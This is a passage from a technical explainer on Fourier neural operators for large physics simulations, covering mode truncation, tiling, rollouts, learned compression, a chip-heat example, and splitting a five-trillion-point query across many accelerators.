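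The physics determines whether the missing modes matter. *A Fast and Accurate Fourier Neural Operator-Based Surrogate for Melt-Pool Prediction* (2026), on metal melting under a laser, justifies truncation on the grounds that long waves describe many solutions well, while short waves are weak or mostly numerical noise. Heat in a uniform block is a good example because its short waves die out fastest.

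Truncation works badly for underwater sound because echoes interfere and form fine stripes of loud and quiet. These stripes are short waves, which an FNO drops. *Mitigating Spectral Bias in Neural Operators for Underwater Transmission Loss Prediction* (2026) reports that the FNO's error consists mostly of the missing stripes, so its method adds a second network to predict them. This error can be hard to notice in a picture of the output, since the prediction looks like a plausible, slightly blurred version of the truth.

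Duruisseaux and colleagues warn that too few modes make the predictions overly smooth, but too many cause aliasing. Aliasing occurs when the nonlinearities produce waves too short for the grid, which then appear as false longer waves. They recommend checking how much of each wavelength the training data contain before choosing the number of modes.

### How fine detail gets through

The other parts of the layer recover some of what truncation removes. The simplest is the pointwise path, which passes the value at every point, including fine detail, to the next layer. In the ring example, adding the two paths gives −2, 1, 0 and 1 for the first ring and −1, 0, 1 and 0 for the second, so the two inputs are different again.

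The nonlinearity then lets this difference spread. After ReLU, the first ring has 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the second has 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.25. The average is one of the modes that the next layer keeps, so that layer's global path can carry the difference to every point. However, distant points receive only a summary of the fine pattern, and with few channels, many patterns produce the same summary. This may be enough for heat, since a spot several millimetres from a group of transistors responds mainly to their total output.

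Nonlinearities also create short waves that were not in the input. ReLU turns a pure one-crest wave of 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, which contains some of the alternating pattern. Li and colleagues found that cutting off the exact solution of a fairly smooth flow at 20 modes left an error of about 2%, but an FNO that kept only 12 modes predicted the flow with an error of 1% or less. The network had evidently produced correct waves that were shorter than any its global path kept.

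It is unclear how far this carries over to rougher problems. *Analysis of Fourier Neural Operators via Effective Field Theory* (2025) finds that the coupling between long and short waves is weak when a network has many channels and its inputs are of moderate size. Skip connections, also called residual connections, add each layer's input directly to its output, which helps preserve short waves in deep networks.

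None of this gives neighbouring points a direct way to exchange fine detail. If a thin insulating layer separates two transistors, the temperature on one side depends on conditions a few micrometres away. The pointwise path doesn't use data from neighbouring points, and the global path is too coarse to capture variation at that scale. Newer operators therefore add local layers, which combine each point with those around it. To keep the weights independent of the grid, a designer has to define the neighbourhood by a physical distance, such as 20 micrometres, rather than by a number of grid points.

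Other operators replace the waves. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026), a review, describes designs based on wavelets, short bursts of a wave at a particular place, and on multigrid methods, which work on the grid at several resolutions. Both suit sharp, local features better than waves that run across the whole field. According to Latent Space, Anandkumar's group switched to spherical harmonics, the natural waves on a globe, for its weather forecasts, which then stayed stable for much longer.

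### What has changed since 2020

The formula at the start of this section is the 2020 version. Duruisseaux and colleagues describe each layer in the current software as having two stages. The first combines the global path with a skip connection and a nonlinearity. The second runs a small neural network at every point, with another skip connection, to restore fine detail. Layers can also rescale their values to keep training stable.

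Kossaifi and colleagues call neural operators "universal learners", citing 2021 work showing that a large enough neural operator can approximate any continuous mapping between fields as closely as desired. This result is little help in working out how many modes, channels and training examples a particular problem needs, so it doesn't guarantee that a given network with 32 modes per axis will be accurate. *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) adds that the choice of modes and starting weights can build a preference for smooth solutions into an FNO. This preference is useful for modeling heat but makes shock waves harder to model.

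Much of the work in 2026 tries to remove this preference. *SirenFNO* (2026) generates the weights from a compact network, instead of storing a separate matrix for every mode, in order to cover all frequencies. *Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers* (2026) lists several other remedies, such as amplifying the short waves inside the network. Another of these remedies passes the operator's smooth prediction to a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many AI image generators, which fills in fine turbulence. The result has a realistic mix of large and small eddies. The small ones are plausible but invented, so an engineer could use them for averages but not to find out what happens at a particular spot.

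The distinction between neural operators and transformers has also become less clear. Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* reports that Anandkumar and colleagues at Caltech and Nvidia have published a framework for turning existing neural networks, including those used for language and image processing, into neural operators. Accelerated Understanding's choice to avoid the transformer therefore doesn't establish which layers the company uses, how many modes those layers keep (if they use modes at all), or how fine detail travels between points.

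## Choosing between one whole query and smaller pieces

A user with a very large problem can give a model the whole space-time grid at once, as Accelerated Understanding says it does, or make the problem smaller first. Four common ways to shrink it are using a coarser grid, cutting the region into tiles, predicting one time step after another, and compressing the field with a second network. All four leave something out, whereas dividing the grid among machines can keep the calculation the same.

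The table applies each method to the illustrative grid with 1,495 points along each axis and one quantity per point.

| Method | Values per pass | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 5 trillion | Early predictions change when later inputs change |
| Every second point along each axis | 310 billion | Peaks rise as the grid gets finer |
| Tiles 0.38 times as wide as the region in each direction of space | 270 billion | Neighbouring tiles disagree where they overlap |
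| One time step at a time | 3.3 billion | Errors grow with the number of steps |
| Learned compression by a factor of 80 to 1,280 | 63 billion to 3.9 billion | Fine detail disappears when a known field is compressed and restored |

### Coarser grids

The simplest method is to keep every second point along each dimension, or average neighbouring points, and run the same model on the result. In four dimensions this leaves a sixteenth of the points. A neural operator can run on the coarser grid without retraining, so an engineer could compare a hundred chip layouts with less computation and run only the best few at full resolution. According to Summify, the founders also consider coarse grids sufficient at this stage.

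Coarse grids fail when the important feature is smaller than the spacing. Suppose a square hot spot is 50 micrometres wide and 20 degrees hotter than its surroundings. If a cell 200 micrometres wide contains the whole spot, the cell's average temperature is only 1.25 degrees above the surroundings. If the program instead keeps single points 200 micrometres apart, it will miss the spot about 15 times out of 16.

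The usual test is to repeat the run on finer grids. If the highest temperature is 81 degrees on the first grid, 88 on one twice as fine and 89 on the next, the second grid is probably fine enough. A neural operator's answer may also stop changing because truncation removes the added detail, so it helps to run a conventional simulation of one small area as well.

Turbulence is harder to coarsen because small eddies affect large ones. AI models tend to smooth out this small-scale detail, so researchers studying magnetic turbulence in plasma used a neural operator for only the first of two stages, according to OLCF's *Tag teaming turbulence* (2026).

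### Tiles

Tiling, which ORBIT-2 uses for its maps, also works with neural operators. Conditions just outside a tile affect what happens near its edge, so each tile's input includes a margin of surrounding data. The program then discards the predictions for the margins.

This works when influence is local. Kossaifi and colleagues use the heat equation to explain why: over a short time, the temperature at a point depends almost entirely on the temperatures nearby. In one dimension, about 99.99% of the influence comes from within a distance of

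4 √(2αt)

where t is the time and α is the constant in the heat equation. For silicon at room temperature, α is about 90 square millimetres per second. After a microsecond, this distance is 0.05 millimetres. A tile 1 millimetre wide then needs only a thin margin, and the program processes about 1.2 times the tile's own area. After a millisecond, the distance is 1.7 millimetres and the program has to process 19 times the tile's area. After a tenth of a second it is 17 millimetres, so every tile needs data from the entire 15-millimetre chip.

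Conventional solvers take very short time steps and exchange data between tiles after each one. A neural operator can jump far ahead in a single pass, but the tiles then need wide margins. Kossaifi and colleagues tested this on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which steep fronts form. When they doubled the prediction time, the tiles needed wider margins to match a network that processed the whole field.

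Some influences travel far even in a short time. In a pipe full of water, for example, a change in pressure at one end reaches the other almost at once, so small tiles would work badly even for short predictions.

Where two tiles' margins overlap, the model predicts the same points twice, and the difference between the predictions gives a rough idea of the error. The predictions can agree and still be wrong, because both tiles may lack the same distant information.

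In 2023, Kossaifi and colleagues tried to give each tile an outline of the whole region with little extra computation. Their multi-grid design combines the tile's full-resolution data with a square twice as wide that keeps every second point, then one four times as wide that keeps every fourth point, and so on until the last square covers the whole region. Before margins are added, every square has the same number of points, so the program can stack them as extra input channels. They also train the model to match slopes as well as values, so that neighbouring tiles join smoothly.

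They combined this with the compact weights described earlier and tested it on two-dimensional turbulent flow, with 10,000 training examples. The results depended on how much of the grid each tile and its margin covered:

| Network | Reduction in points per pass | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FNO | None | 2.54% |
| Compact weights, no tiles | None | 1.39% |
| Compact weights and multi-grid tiles | 1.78 times | 0.85% |
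| Compact weights and multi-grid tiles | 7 times | 1.89% |

At sevenfold compression, the tiled network still beat the ordinary FNO but did worse than a network with compact weights and no tiles. The untiled network also had more weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tiling.

The sevenfold figure refers to the input for one tile. The total amount of data goes up because the margins overlap. With 16 tiles, for example, the program processes about 2.3 times as many points as the original grid contains. Tiling saves memory, which can leave room for a better network. On a 512 × 512 grid, an ordinary FNO could have only 12 channels before it filled the GPU, and its error was 6.1%. With 16 tiles and compact weights, 80 channels fit and the error fell to 1.3%.

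Newer methods let the tiles exchange information. *A Learning-based Domain Decomposition Method* (2025) starts with a rough guess for the whole region. A neural operator then solves each overlapping tile, taking the conditions at its edges from the current guess. The program blends the tiles into a new guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Neural-Schwarz Tiling for Geometry-Universal PDE Solving at Scale* (2026) uses the same idea to apply a network trained only on small patches to much larger and more complicated shapes. *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (2025) uses it to improve an existing operator's predictions of how fluid seeps through a porous material.

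These methods handle long-range influence better than isolated tiles, but they need more computation. Information typically moves about one tile per round, so with 15 tiles across a chip, the left edge takes about 14 rounds to affect the right edge. The answer can also stop changing and still be wrong, because the local network may make the same mistake every round.

### One time step after another

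A rollout is the stepping approach that Li and colleagues tested, in which the network's predictions become its next inputs. Each step on the 1,495-point grid has 3.3 billion input values and 3.3 billion output values, or about 27 gigabytes in total at four bytes per value. The user can run as many steps as necessary.

The disadvantage is that errors accumulate. Suppose each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. After n steps, the total is

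ε (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = ε (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, the total error is 1% if g is 0.9, 10% if g is 1 (where the sum is nε), and 260% if g is 1.05. Heat in a block with cooled edges has a g below 1, because heat flow evens out differences. Turbulence and weather are chaotic, so small errors grow and g is above 1.

The network can make this worse. *Lost in Latent Space* (Rozet, Ohana and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rollout gradually produces inputs unlike the training data, on which the network is less accurate. One remedy is to predict several moments per pass so that there are fewer steps. Others are to train the network on its own predictions or to add noise to its training inputs.

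The best-known long rollouts from Anandkumar's line of work are weather forecasts. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, describes a model that moves forward six hours per step and stays stable for 60 days, or 240 steps. The model can produce a 60-day forecast in under four minutes on one GPU.

Part of the explanation is geometric. On a flat grid of latitude and longitude, points crowd together near the poles, and an ordinary Fourier transform treats the North and South Poles as neighbours. Small errors like this can build up over hundreds of steps. FourCastNet 3 instead uses spherical harmonics for its global layers, so a weather pattern follows the same rules anywhere on the globe. Its local layers also work on the sphere. The model worked best with four local layers for every global one.

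The training differs as well as the geometry. It compares the strength of waves of every length with real weather data, which discourages both blurring and false fine detail. A later training phase also includes rollouts of four steps. Bonev and colleagues hypothesize that the architecture and the training objective together keep the fine detail stable.

A stable forecast can still be wrong about a particular day. After 15 days, waves of every length in FourCastNet 3's forecasts had a strength within about 20% of the correct value. The storms therefore had realistic sizes, but they could be in the wrong places. An engineer could use a rollout like this to estimate how often a part overheats, but not to predict whether it will overheat at a given moment.

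FourCastNet 3 also shrinks its input. Its first layer reduces a grid of 721 × 1,440 points to 360 × 720, a quarter as many, and its last layer restores the original size. If Accelerated Understanding's model really does no compression, it differs from FourCastNet 3 in this respect.

### The whole history in one pass

Unlike a rollout, a network that predicts every moment at once never uses its own output as input. It can take in a full schedule of heat sources, and machines can work on early and late moments in parallel. But in tests by Li and colleagues, it beat stepping on only some flows.

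Using one whole query does not make chaotic systems predictable. A tiny difference in the starting state of a turbulent flow still leads to a very different flow later. A network trained to minimize its average error tends to output an average of the possible outcomes, which looks blurred.

Training also fixes the time span. If every training example lasts 10 milliseconds, a finer grid adds more moments within that span but does not extend the prediction beyond it. To predict further, the user has to use the last predicted moment as a new starting state, which is a rollout with long steps. This may be a sensible compromise. Dividing 1,495 moments into 15 blocks of about 100 would mean about 330 billion points per pass, and the model would reuse its own output only 14 times.

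Another risk is that predictions may depend on later inputs. A Fourier layer that runs along the time axis combines information from all times, so a heat source that switches on at 8 milliseconds could change the predicted temperature at 5 milliseconds. A user can test for this by running the model twice, with heat sources that are identical for the first 5 milliseconds and different afterwards. Any difference between the two predictions for the first 5 milliseconds is an error. A model that receives only the starting state does not have this problem, because its input contains nothing from later times.

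According to Summify, the founders say neural models can learn principles such as causality across different areas of physics. But a network that learned causality from examples could still violate it on unfamiliar inputs, unless its design prevents later inputs from affecting earlier outputs.

### Learned compression

The fourth method uses two networks. The first, an autoencoder, learns to turn a field into a much smaller set of numbers and back. The second, an emulator, predicts how those numbers change over time.

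Rozet and colleagues tested how far they could take this on three datasets from the Well:

- Gas with colliding shock waves, in two dimensions, with 512 × 512 points and five values at each point.
- Convection in a layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above, in two dimensions, with 512 × 128 points and four values at each.
- Turbulent gas between the stars, in three dimensions, with 64 × 64 × 64 points and six values at each.

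In the shock-wave test, one moment contains about 1.3 million numbers. The mildest compression reduced these to 16,384 (a factor of 80), and the strongest reduced them to 1,024 (a factor of 1,280). The emulators in the compressed rows below are diffusion models, which can generate several possible futures from one starting state. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is about as bad as predicting the field's average everywhere.

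| Test | Compression | Late error from compression alone | Early prediction error | Late prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock waves | None | – | 0.138 | 1.102 |
| Shock waves | 80 times | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.395 |
| Shock waves | 1,280 times | 0.144 | 0.093 | 0.400 |
| Convection | None | – | 0.185 | 0.918 |
| Convection | 64 times | 0.019 | 0.171 | 0.704 |
| Convection | 1,024 times | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.670 |
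| Interstellar gas | 48 times | 0.129 | 0.296 | 0.673 |
| Interstellar gas | 768 times | 0.276 | 0.425 | 0.694 |

Stronger compression made the restored fields clearly worse but hardly changed the late predictions, because by then most of the error came from predicting the motion. It did more harm to the early predictions for interstellar gas, where other errors had less time to build up.

The comparison with the uncompressed networks is less straightforward because they were not diffusion models and did not process every point separately, but grouped the points into patches of 16 × 16. When Rozet and colleagues used a non-diffusion network on shock-wave data compressed 80 times, the late error was 0.500. So compression still helped, but some of the improvement in the table comes from the diffusion model.

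This is the strongest evidence here that many problems do not need every point. It applies best to the overall motion of a fluid. In the late shock-wave predictions, the error in the strength of the shortest waves rose from 18% at 80 times compression to 57% at 1,280 times. Rozet and colleagues expect similar results for other fluids but are cautious about other kinds of physics. Their largest grid had 262,144 points at each moment, so the result may not hold for much larger grids with a wider range of detail.

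If it did carry over, compression by a factor of 1,280 would reduce five trillion values to 3.9 billion, or about 16 gigabytes at four bytes each. That would fit on a single accelerator. The autoencoder would still have to read all the original values, but it could do so one moment or one block at a time.

Before training an emulator, users can test the autoencoder by compressing and restoring known fields. If a narrow hot spot disappears, the emulator is unlikely to predict it correctly. The test fields should include unusual cases, such as a crack or a gap in the material, because an autoencoder may replace a feature absent from its training data with something more typical.

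### A worked example: heat in a chip package

Dastin reports that the company wants to use its model to improve the materials and temperatures of chips. The company has not published the dimensions of any such problem, so all the sizes in this example are assumptions.

The chip is 15 millimetres wide and sits in a package measuring 50 × 50 × 5 millimetres. The engineer wants to know the temperature at 1,000 moments and needs five grid points across the smallest feature. With a spacing of h millimetres, a uniform grid has

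N = 1,000 × (50 × 50 × 5) / h³

points in space and time.

| Smallest feature | Spacing | Points at one moment | Points at 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 micrometres, such as a block of circuits | 100 micrometres | 12.5 million | 12.5 billion |
| 50 micrometres, such as a small hot spot | 10 micrometres | 12.5 billion | 12.5 trillion |
| 5 micrometres, such as a vertical wire through the chip | 1 micrometre | 12.5 trillion | 12.5 quadrillion |

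The uniform grid reaches one trillion points when the smallest feature is about 116 micrometres wide, and five trillion when it is about 68 micrometres wide. If the engineer needs only the final, steady temperatures, the grid has to cover only one moment, and it reaches five trillion points only when the smallest feature is less than 7 micrometres wide.

Most of those points are unnecessary, because fine temperature patterns fade quickly with distance from their source. In a uniform material at a steady temperature, a pattern that repeats every 100 micrometres has only e^(−2π), or about 0.2%, of its original strength 100 micrometres away. The engineer can therefore use a fine grid near the transistors and coarser ones elsewhere:

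- A layer covering the whole chip and extending 100 micrometres above and below the transistors, with points 10 micrometres apart, has 45 million points.
- A surrounding zone of 17 × 17 × 1 millimetres, with points 25 micrometres apart, adds about 16 million.
- The rest of the package, with points 100 micrometres apart, adds about 12 million.

The total is about 73 million points per moment, or 73 billion for the whole history. That is about 170 times fewer than the uniform grid needs for the same 50-micrometre features.

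With 5-micrometre features, the fine layer can be ten times thinner, but its points must be ten times closer together in every direction. If these features cover the whole chip, the fine layer alone has 4.5 billion points per moment and 4.5 trillion over 1,000 moments, so an uneven grid would be nearly as large as the company's test. If they cover only 1% of the chip, the total drops well below a trillion. A stack of chips with fine wires running through it would need more points, because the detail would fill a volume instead of a thin layer.

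Resolving time can be an even bigger problem than resolving space. A 50-micrometre hot spot in silicon responds to a change in power within about 30 microseconds, while the whole package may take seconds to warm up. With a reading every 10 microseconds, 1,000 moments cover only 10 milliseconds. Ten seconds would take a million moments, which is still 73 trillion points on the uneven grid. It would be more practical to calculate the slow warming on a coarse grid with widely spaced moments, then use the fine grid for a few short periods of interest.

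An ordinary FNO needs evenly spaced points, so a designer could either store each zone as its own uniform grid, much as Kossaifi and colleagues stack squares of different sizes, or use an operator built for irregular meshes. *PGD-NO* (Zhong, 2026) presents a neural operator for three-dimensional industrial simulations on the scale of a million points. The uneven chip grid, with 73 million points per moment, is much closer to that size than the uniform one, with 12.5 billion. Accelerated Understanding has not said whether its model accepts uneven grids. If it needs uniform ones, many of the points in a very large chip query would describe parts of the package where the temperature barely changes between neighboring points.

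## Dividing one query among many machines

The raw data, 20 terabytes at four bytes per number, are far too large to fit in one accelerator's memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin accelerators each have 288 gigabytes of fast memory. A node usually contains eight accelerators, and Nvidia's large racks contain 72.

| Unit | Fast memory | Units needed for the 20 TB input | Units needed for 640 TB of working data |
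|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 288 GB | 70 | 2,223 |
| Node of 8 accelerators | 2.3 TB | 9 | 278 |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | 20.7 TB | 1 | 31 |

The raw input would just fit in one rack, but the model's internal channels take much more memory. With 64 of them at every grid point, at two bytes each, the working data come to

5 trillion points × 64 channels × 2 bytes = 640 terabytes

This would completely fill about 2,200 accelerators. A simple program needs roughly twice as much memory, because it keeps a layer's input until it has finished computing the output. A network with 20 channels would need only 200 terabytes, or about 700 accelerators.

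The weights take up much less memory. A trillion parameters at four bytes each need 4 terabytes. In large language models, the weights usually take up more memory than the text being processed, so engineers designed much of the standard software for multi-machine AI to divide the weights. Witte, Hewett and colleagues (2022) explain in *SciAI4Industry* why the common methods do not help with very large fields. In data parallelism, each accelerator processes different samples, so at least one whole sample has to fit on it. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator runs different layers of the network. With only one sample to process, the accelerators take turns, and a single layer's data may still be too large for any of them.

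Domain decomposition divides the grid instead. Each machine stores and processes one part of the field, and the machines exchange data when a calculation needs values from another part. Conventional simulations have worked this way for decades. Together, the parts give the same result as one very large computer would, unlike separate tiles, which lack information from outside their margins.

### A distributed query, step by step

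This procedure is based on the work of Witte and colleagues and on an earlier program by an overlapping team. *Model-Parallel Fourier Neural Operators as Learned Surrogates for Large-Scale Parametric PDEs* (Grady, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier program. The sizes are illustrative, and Accelerated Understanding's system may work differently.

The grid has 1,495 points along each of the axes x, y, z and t. Dividing it along x alone would not be enough, because even a slice one point thick has 3.3 billion points and needs 428 gigabytes for 64 channels, more than one accelerator can hold. Suppose the program divides both x and y into 65 parts, which splits the grid among 4,225 accelerators. Each accelerator then holds a block of 23 × 23 columns, and every column covers the full depth z and the whole time span t. The block has 1.2 billion points, and its channels take up 151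 gigabytes, about half of the accelerator's memory.

1. Each accelerator reads its own block from storage, about 4.7 gigabytes. No machine has to load the whole grid.
2. Each accelerator converts the physical values at its points into channels. This needs no data from other machines.
3. Each accelerator applies the Fourier transform along z and t, the two axes it holds in full. It keeps the 32 modes with the longest wavelengths along each and drops the rest. The data in the whole cluster shrink to about 1.2 terabytes, though the accelerators also keep the original channels for the pointwise path.
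4. The accelerators exchange data so that the grid is no longer split along x and y. This is the re-partition. Each accelerator now has complete x–y planes, but only for a few of the z and t modes.
5. Each accelerator applies the transform along x and y and again keeps 32 modes per axis. About 0.5 gigabytes remain in the whole cluster.
6. The accelerators multiply the modes by the learned weights. Every mode has its own weights, so an accelerator stores only the weights for the modes it handles.
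7. The program reverses the steps. It applies the inverse transform along x and y, re-partitions the data back into columns, fills in zeros for the dropped modes, and applies the inverse transform along z and t.
8. Each accelerator adds the pointwise path and applies the nonlinearity to its own points. The next layer starts again from step 3.
9. After the last layer, each accelerator converts its channels into physical quantities and writes its part of the output to storage.

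All accelerators have to use the same pointwise weights in steps 2, 8 and 9. When Grady and colleagues gave each part of a 2 × 2 division its own weights in a fluid-flow test, visible seams appeared where the parts met.

Step 4 is more complicated at this scale because there are only 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations of z and t modes, too few for each of the 4,225 accelerators to have one. The program can give different channels of the same mode to different accelerators for step 5, then bring the channels together for step 6, where the weights mix them. This extra exchange moves only about 0.5 gigabytes. The program by Grady and colleagues takes a simpler approach, in which accelerators with no surviving modes skip the multiplication.

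### Why the order does not matter

A wave in two dimensions is the product of a wave along x and a wave along y. A program can therefore transform a field along one axis and then the other, in either order. Mathematicians call such a transform separable.

A grid of four points is enough to check this. Along an axis with two points, the Fourier transform consists of the sum and the difference of their values. Suppose machine A holds the top row, with temperatures 9 and 5, and machine B holds the bottom row, with 2 and 4.

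| | Sum of the row | Difference within the row |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A (9, 5) | 14 | 4 |
| Machine B (2, 4) | 6 | −2 |
| Sum of A and B | 20 | 2 |
| A minus B | 8 | 6 |

The last two rows contain the four modes: 20, 2, 8 and 6. Starting with the columns gives the same numbers. The column sums are 11 and 9, which add up to 20 and differ by 2. The differences within the columns are 7 and 1, which add up to 8 and differ by 6.

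Suppose the network keeps only the modes that do not vary along a row, 20 and 8. Both come from the row sums alone, so each machine can drop its difference before the exchange and send one number instead of two. Similarly, dropping most of the z and t modes in step 3 removes only numbers that the program would have discarded later.

On real hardware the results can differ in the last digits, because computers round after each addition and a different order gives different rounding.

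### How much data the machines exchange

The order has a large effect on the traffic. After a Fourier transform, each value is a complex number, which takes eight bytes in single precision. Without early truncation, one re-partition would involve

1,495⁴ × 64 × 8 bytes ≈ 2.6 petabytes

If the program first reduces z and t to 32 modes each, the amount is

1,495² × 32² × 64 × 8 bytes ≈ 1.2 terabytes

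which is about 2,200 times less. The table assumes that each accelerator can send 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of a 400-gigabit link.

| | Exchange all modes | Truncate first |
|---|---|---|
| Data per exchange, whole cluster | 2.6 PB | 1.2 TB |
| Data per exchange, one accelerator | 606 GB | 0.28 GB |
| Minimum time per exchange | 12 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| Minimum time for four layers (eight exchanges) | 97 seconds | 44 milliseconds |

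The real times would be longer. In each exchange, every accelerator sends a message to every other one, for a total of about 18 million messages. With early truncation, each message is only about 66 kilobytes, so the delay in starting it can matter more than its size.

Witte and colleagues introduced this ordering to improve on the earlier program, which exchanged the full data four times per layer, while theirs needs two exchanges. In their examples, their program dropped about 80% of the modes along each of three axes before exchanging any data, which made each exchange about 160 times smaller.

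Early truncation reduces traffic less when the neural network keeps more modes. If it kept half the modes along every axis to carry more fine detail, traffic would fall only fourfold, to 640 terabytes per exchange. A more detailed global path therefore requires faster connections between the machines as well as more weights.

Even the version that exchanges whole fields between machines is possible on a supercomputer. The turbulence simulations by Yeung and colleagues on Frontier do this on grids of up to 35 trillion points, and they also rely on Fourier transforms. Distributing a transform over more than five trillion points is therefore established technology. Whether a trained network of that size gives useful answers is untested.

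### Halo exchange for local layers

In operators that also have local layers, computing a point at the edge of a block requires values from neighbouring points on another machine. Before each local layer, every accelerator therefore sends its neighbours a copy of the points along their shared boundary. These copied points are called the halo, and replacing them with current values is called a halo exchange.

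For example, machine A might hold points 1 to 4 of a row and machine B points 5 to 8. A local layer replaces each value with the average of itself and its two immediate neighbours. A needs the value at point 5 to update point 4, and B needs the value at point 4 to update point 5, so each machine sends one number to the other. Both numbers are out of date after the update, so the machines have to exchange new ones before the next local layer.

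Halos can require a lot of data transfer. If a local layer reaches 20 micrometres and the points are 10 micrometres apart, each block of 23 × 23 columns needs two extra columns on every side, which makes it 27 × 27, or 38% more columns. With 64 channels, each accelerator receives about 57 gigabytes per local layer, which takes over a second at 50 gigabytes a second. This is about 200 times as much data as in a truncated re-partition, because the halo contains every point at full resolution.

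More compact blocks have less boundary. If the program cut all four axes into eight parts, for 4,096 accelerators, the same halo would add only about 9%. But then no accelerator would hold a complete axis, so the procedure above could not truncate anything before the first re-partition. A network with both kinds of layer therefore needs a compromise between compact blocks and complete axes.

### Published tests

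The two teams tested their programs on much smaller problems. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1.

| Test | Grid (x × y × z × t) | Output values | Accelerators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grady and colleagues, speed test | 512 × 512 × 512 × 20 | 2.7 billion | 512 A100s | None (timing only) |
| Grady and colleagues, CO₂ underground | 60 × 60 × 64 × 30 | 6.9 million | 4 V100s | Error of about 40% on validation data |
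| Witte and colleagues, flow around a sphere | 130 × 130 × 130 × 64 | 141 million | 8 A100s | R² of 0.973 |
| Witte and colleagues, CO₂ underground | 262 × 118 × 64 × 86 | 170 million | 8 A100s | R² of 0.949 |

Grady and colleagues ran the speed test on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California. They started with 64 × 64 × 64 points in space on one accelerator and enlarged the grid in step with the number of accelerators. With perfect division, the run time would stay constant. They report "slightly imperfect scaling", which they attribute to the exchanges between all the machines, but do not give a percentage. They also kept the original spatial grid and extended the history to 10,240 moments, which gives the same total number of data points as the largest spatial grid. Limits on their use of the machine stopped them from going further. The five-trillion-data-point prompt is about 1,900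 times larger than either of these two largest runs.

Witte and colleagues measured efficiency on a single node. With up to eight accelerators, domain decomposition achieved more than 90% of the ideal speed for predictions and more than 95% with the training calculations included. When the network processed one sample at a time, pipeline parallelism achieved 50% on two accelerators and 25% on four, so the extra accelerators did not increase speed.

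These figures do not apply directly to thousands of accelerators. Within the node, each accelerator could exchange up to 600 gigabytes a second with the others, but Perlmutter's network carries up to 100 gigabytes a second between nodes. Witte and colleagues expect lower efficiency across several nodes.

In the CO₂ test by Grady and colleagues, the network's error on its 800 training examples kept falling while its error on new ones stalled at about 40%, which usually means that a network is memorizing its training data. The team considered the predictions good enough to help choose storage sites. That may be true if the user only needs to know roughly where the gas goes, but 40% is a large error for anything more exact.

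The network that Witte and colleagues trained on 1,600 simulated CO₂ examples did better, but its R² of 0.949 still means a typical error of about 23% of the data's standard deviation. Its main advantage is speed. A prediction takes about 0.12 seconds on eight accelerators, compared with 6.8 hours for a conventional simulation on a machine with eight virtual processors. When the cost of generating the training data and training the network is included, the network becomes cheaper than conventional simulation after 1,848 predictions. For the flow around a sphere, where a conventional run takes only 15 minutes, the break-even point is 19,188 predictions.

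In 2022, Witte and colleagues had to specify by hand how to divide every array in the network. Later work has made the method easier to use. Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo, an open-source library for physics networks, includes a tool called ShardTensor, which tracks how a field is divided among GPUs and handles much of the communication, including halo exchange.

The most relevant recent example from Anandkumar's research is FourCastNet 3, a weather model that Bonev and colleagues trained on 1,024 or more GPUs by combining domain decomposition with data parallelism. Each group of GPUs split one map of the globe, and different groups worked on different samples. The input has only about a million grid points at each time step, so the number of GPUs in a training run is a poor guide to the size of a single sample.

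### Why a query can be larger than a training sample

The company's reported query was about five times the size of its training inputs, and memory gives a simple reason for such a gap.

When answering a query, the program can delete each layer's channels as soon as the next layer is finished. During training, it has to keep them because it needs the values that went into each layer to calculate that layer's gradients, which measure how changing each weight would change the error. It calculates the gradients after each prediction, working backwards through the layers.

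As a rough illustration, a query needs two copies of the channel data, one for the current layer's input and one for its output. Training a network with eight layers needs about ten copies, eight for saved inputs and two for working space. A cluster that could train on one trillion points could then run a query with five trillion. This matches the company's figures, but may be a coincidence, since the founders have not said how many layers the model has or whether they used the same cluster for training and the query.

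Tests by Witte and colleagues suggest that training can need even more. Eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes each could hold only two samples of the flow around a sphere, with 281 million output values in total. That is about 2,300 bytes of memory per value, although some of the memory may have been unused. By comparison, a query with 64 two-byte channels needs 128 bytes per point for one copy, or 256 for two. At 2,300 bytes per value, training on one trillion points would take about 8,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, and training on five trillion would take about 40,000.

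Developers can reduce these numbers with checkpointing, which stores only some of the layers' inputs and recalculates the others when needed. This uses less memory but more computation.

Storing the training data is another limit. Witte and colleagues used 3,200 samples for the flow around a sphere. That many samples with a trillion values each would take about 13 petabytes at four bytes per value, whereas a query needs only one input. According to Summify, the founders start training with simpler equations and lower resolutions, which would reduce the number of very large samples they need.

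### Fewer machines and more time

Despite Dastin's remark about a lone computer, one machine could handle such a query for some designs, if the user were willing to wait.

In an FNO that keeps 32 modes per axis, all the information that travels between distant points passes through about a million modes. With 64 channels, the modes take up only half a gigabyte per layer. Once the program has them, it can calculate a layer's output at any point from the modes and that point's channels, without storing other points' channels.

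A single accelerator could therefore read the grid from disk in small blocks. On the first pass, it converts each block into channels, adds the block's contribution to the modes, and deletes the channels. On the second pass, it recalculates the channels, uses the stored modes to apply the first layer, and collects the modes for the second layer. A four-layer network needs five passes, and the last one writes the output. The result is the same as on thousands of accelerators, apart from rounding.

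Reading 20 terabytes five times takes just under three hours at 10 gigabytes a second. Repeating the earlier layers on every pass brings the arithmetic to about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 20 trillion operations a second, well below the peak speed of a current accelerator, that takes about 19 hours. With 4,225 accelerators at the same speed and no repeated layers, the arithmetic takes about 8 seconds.

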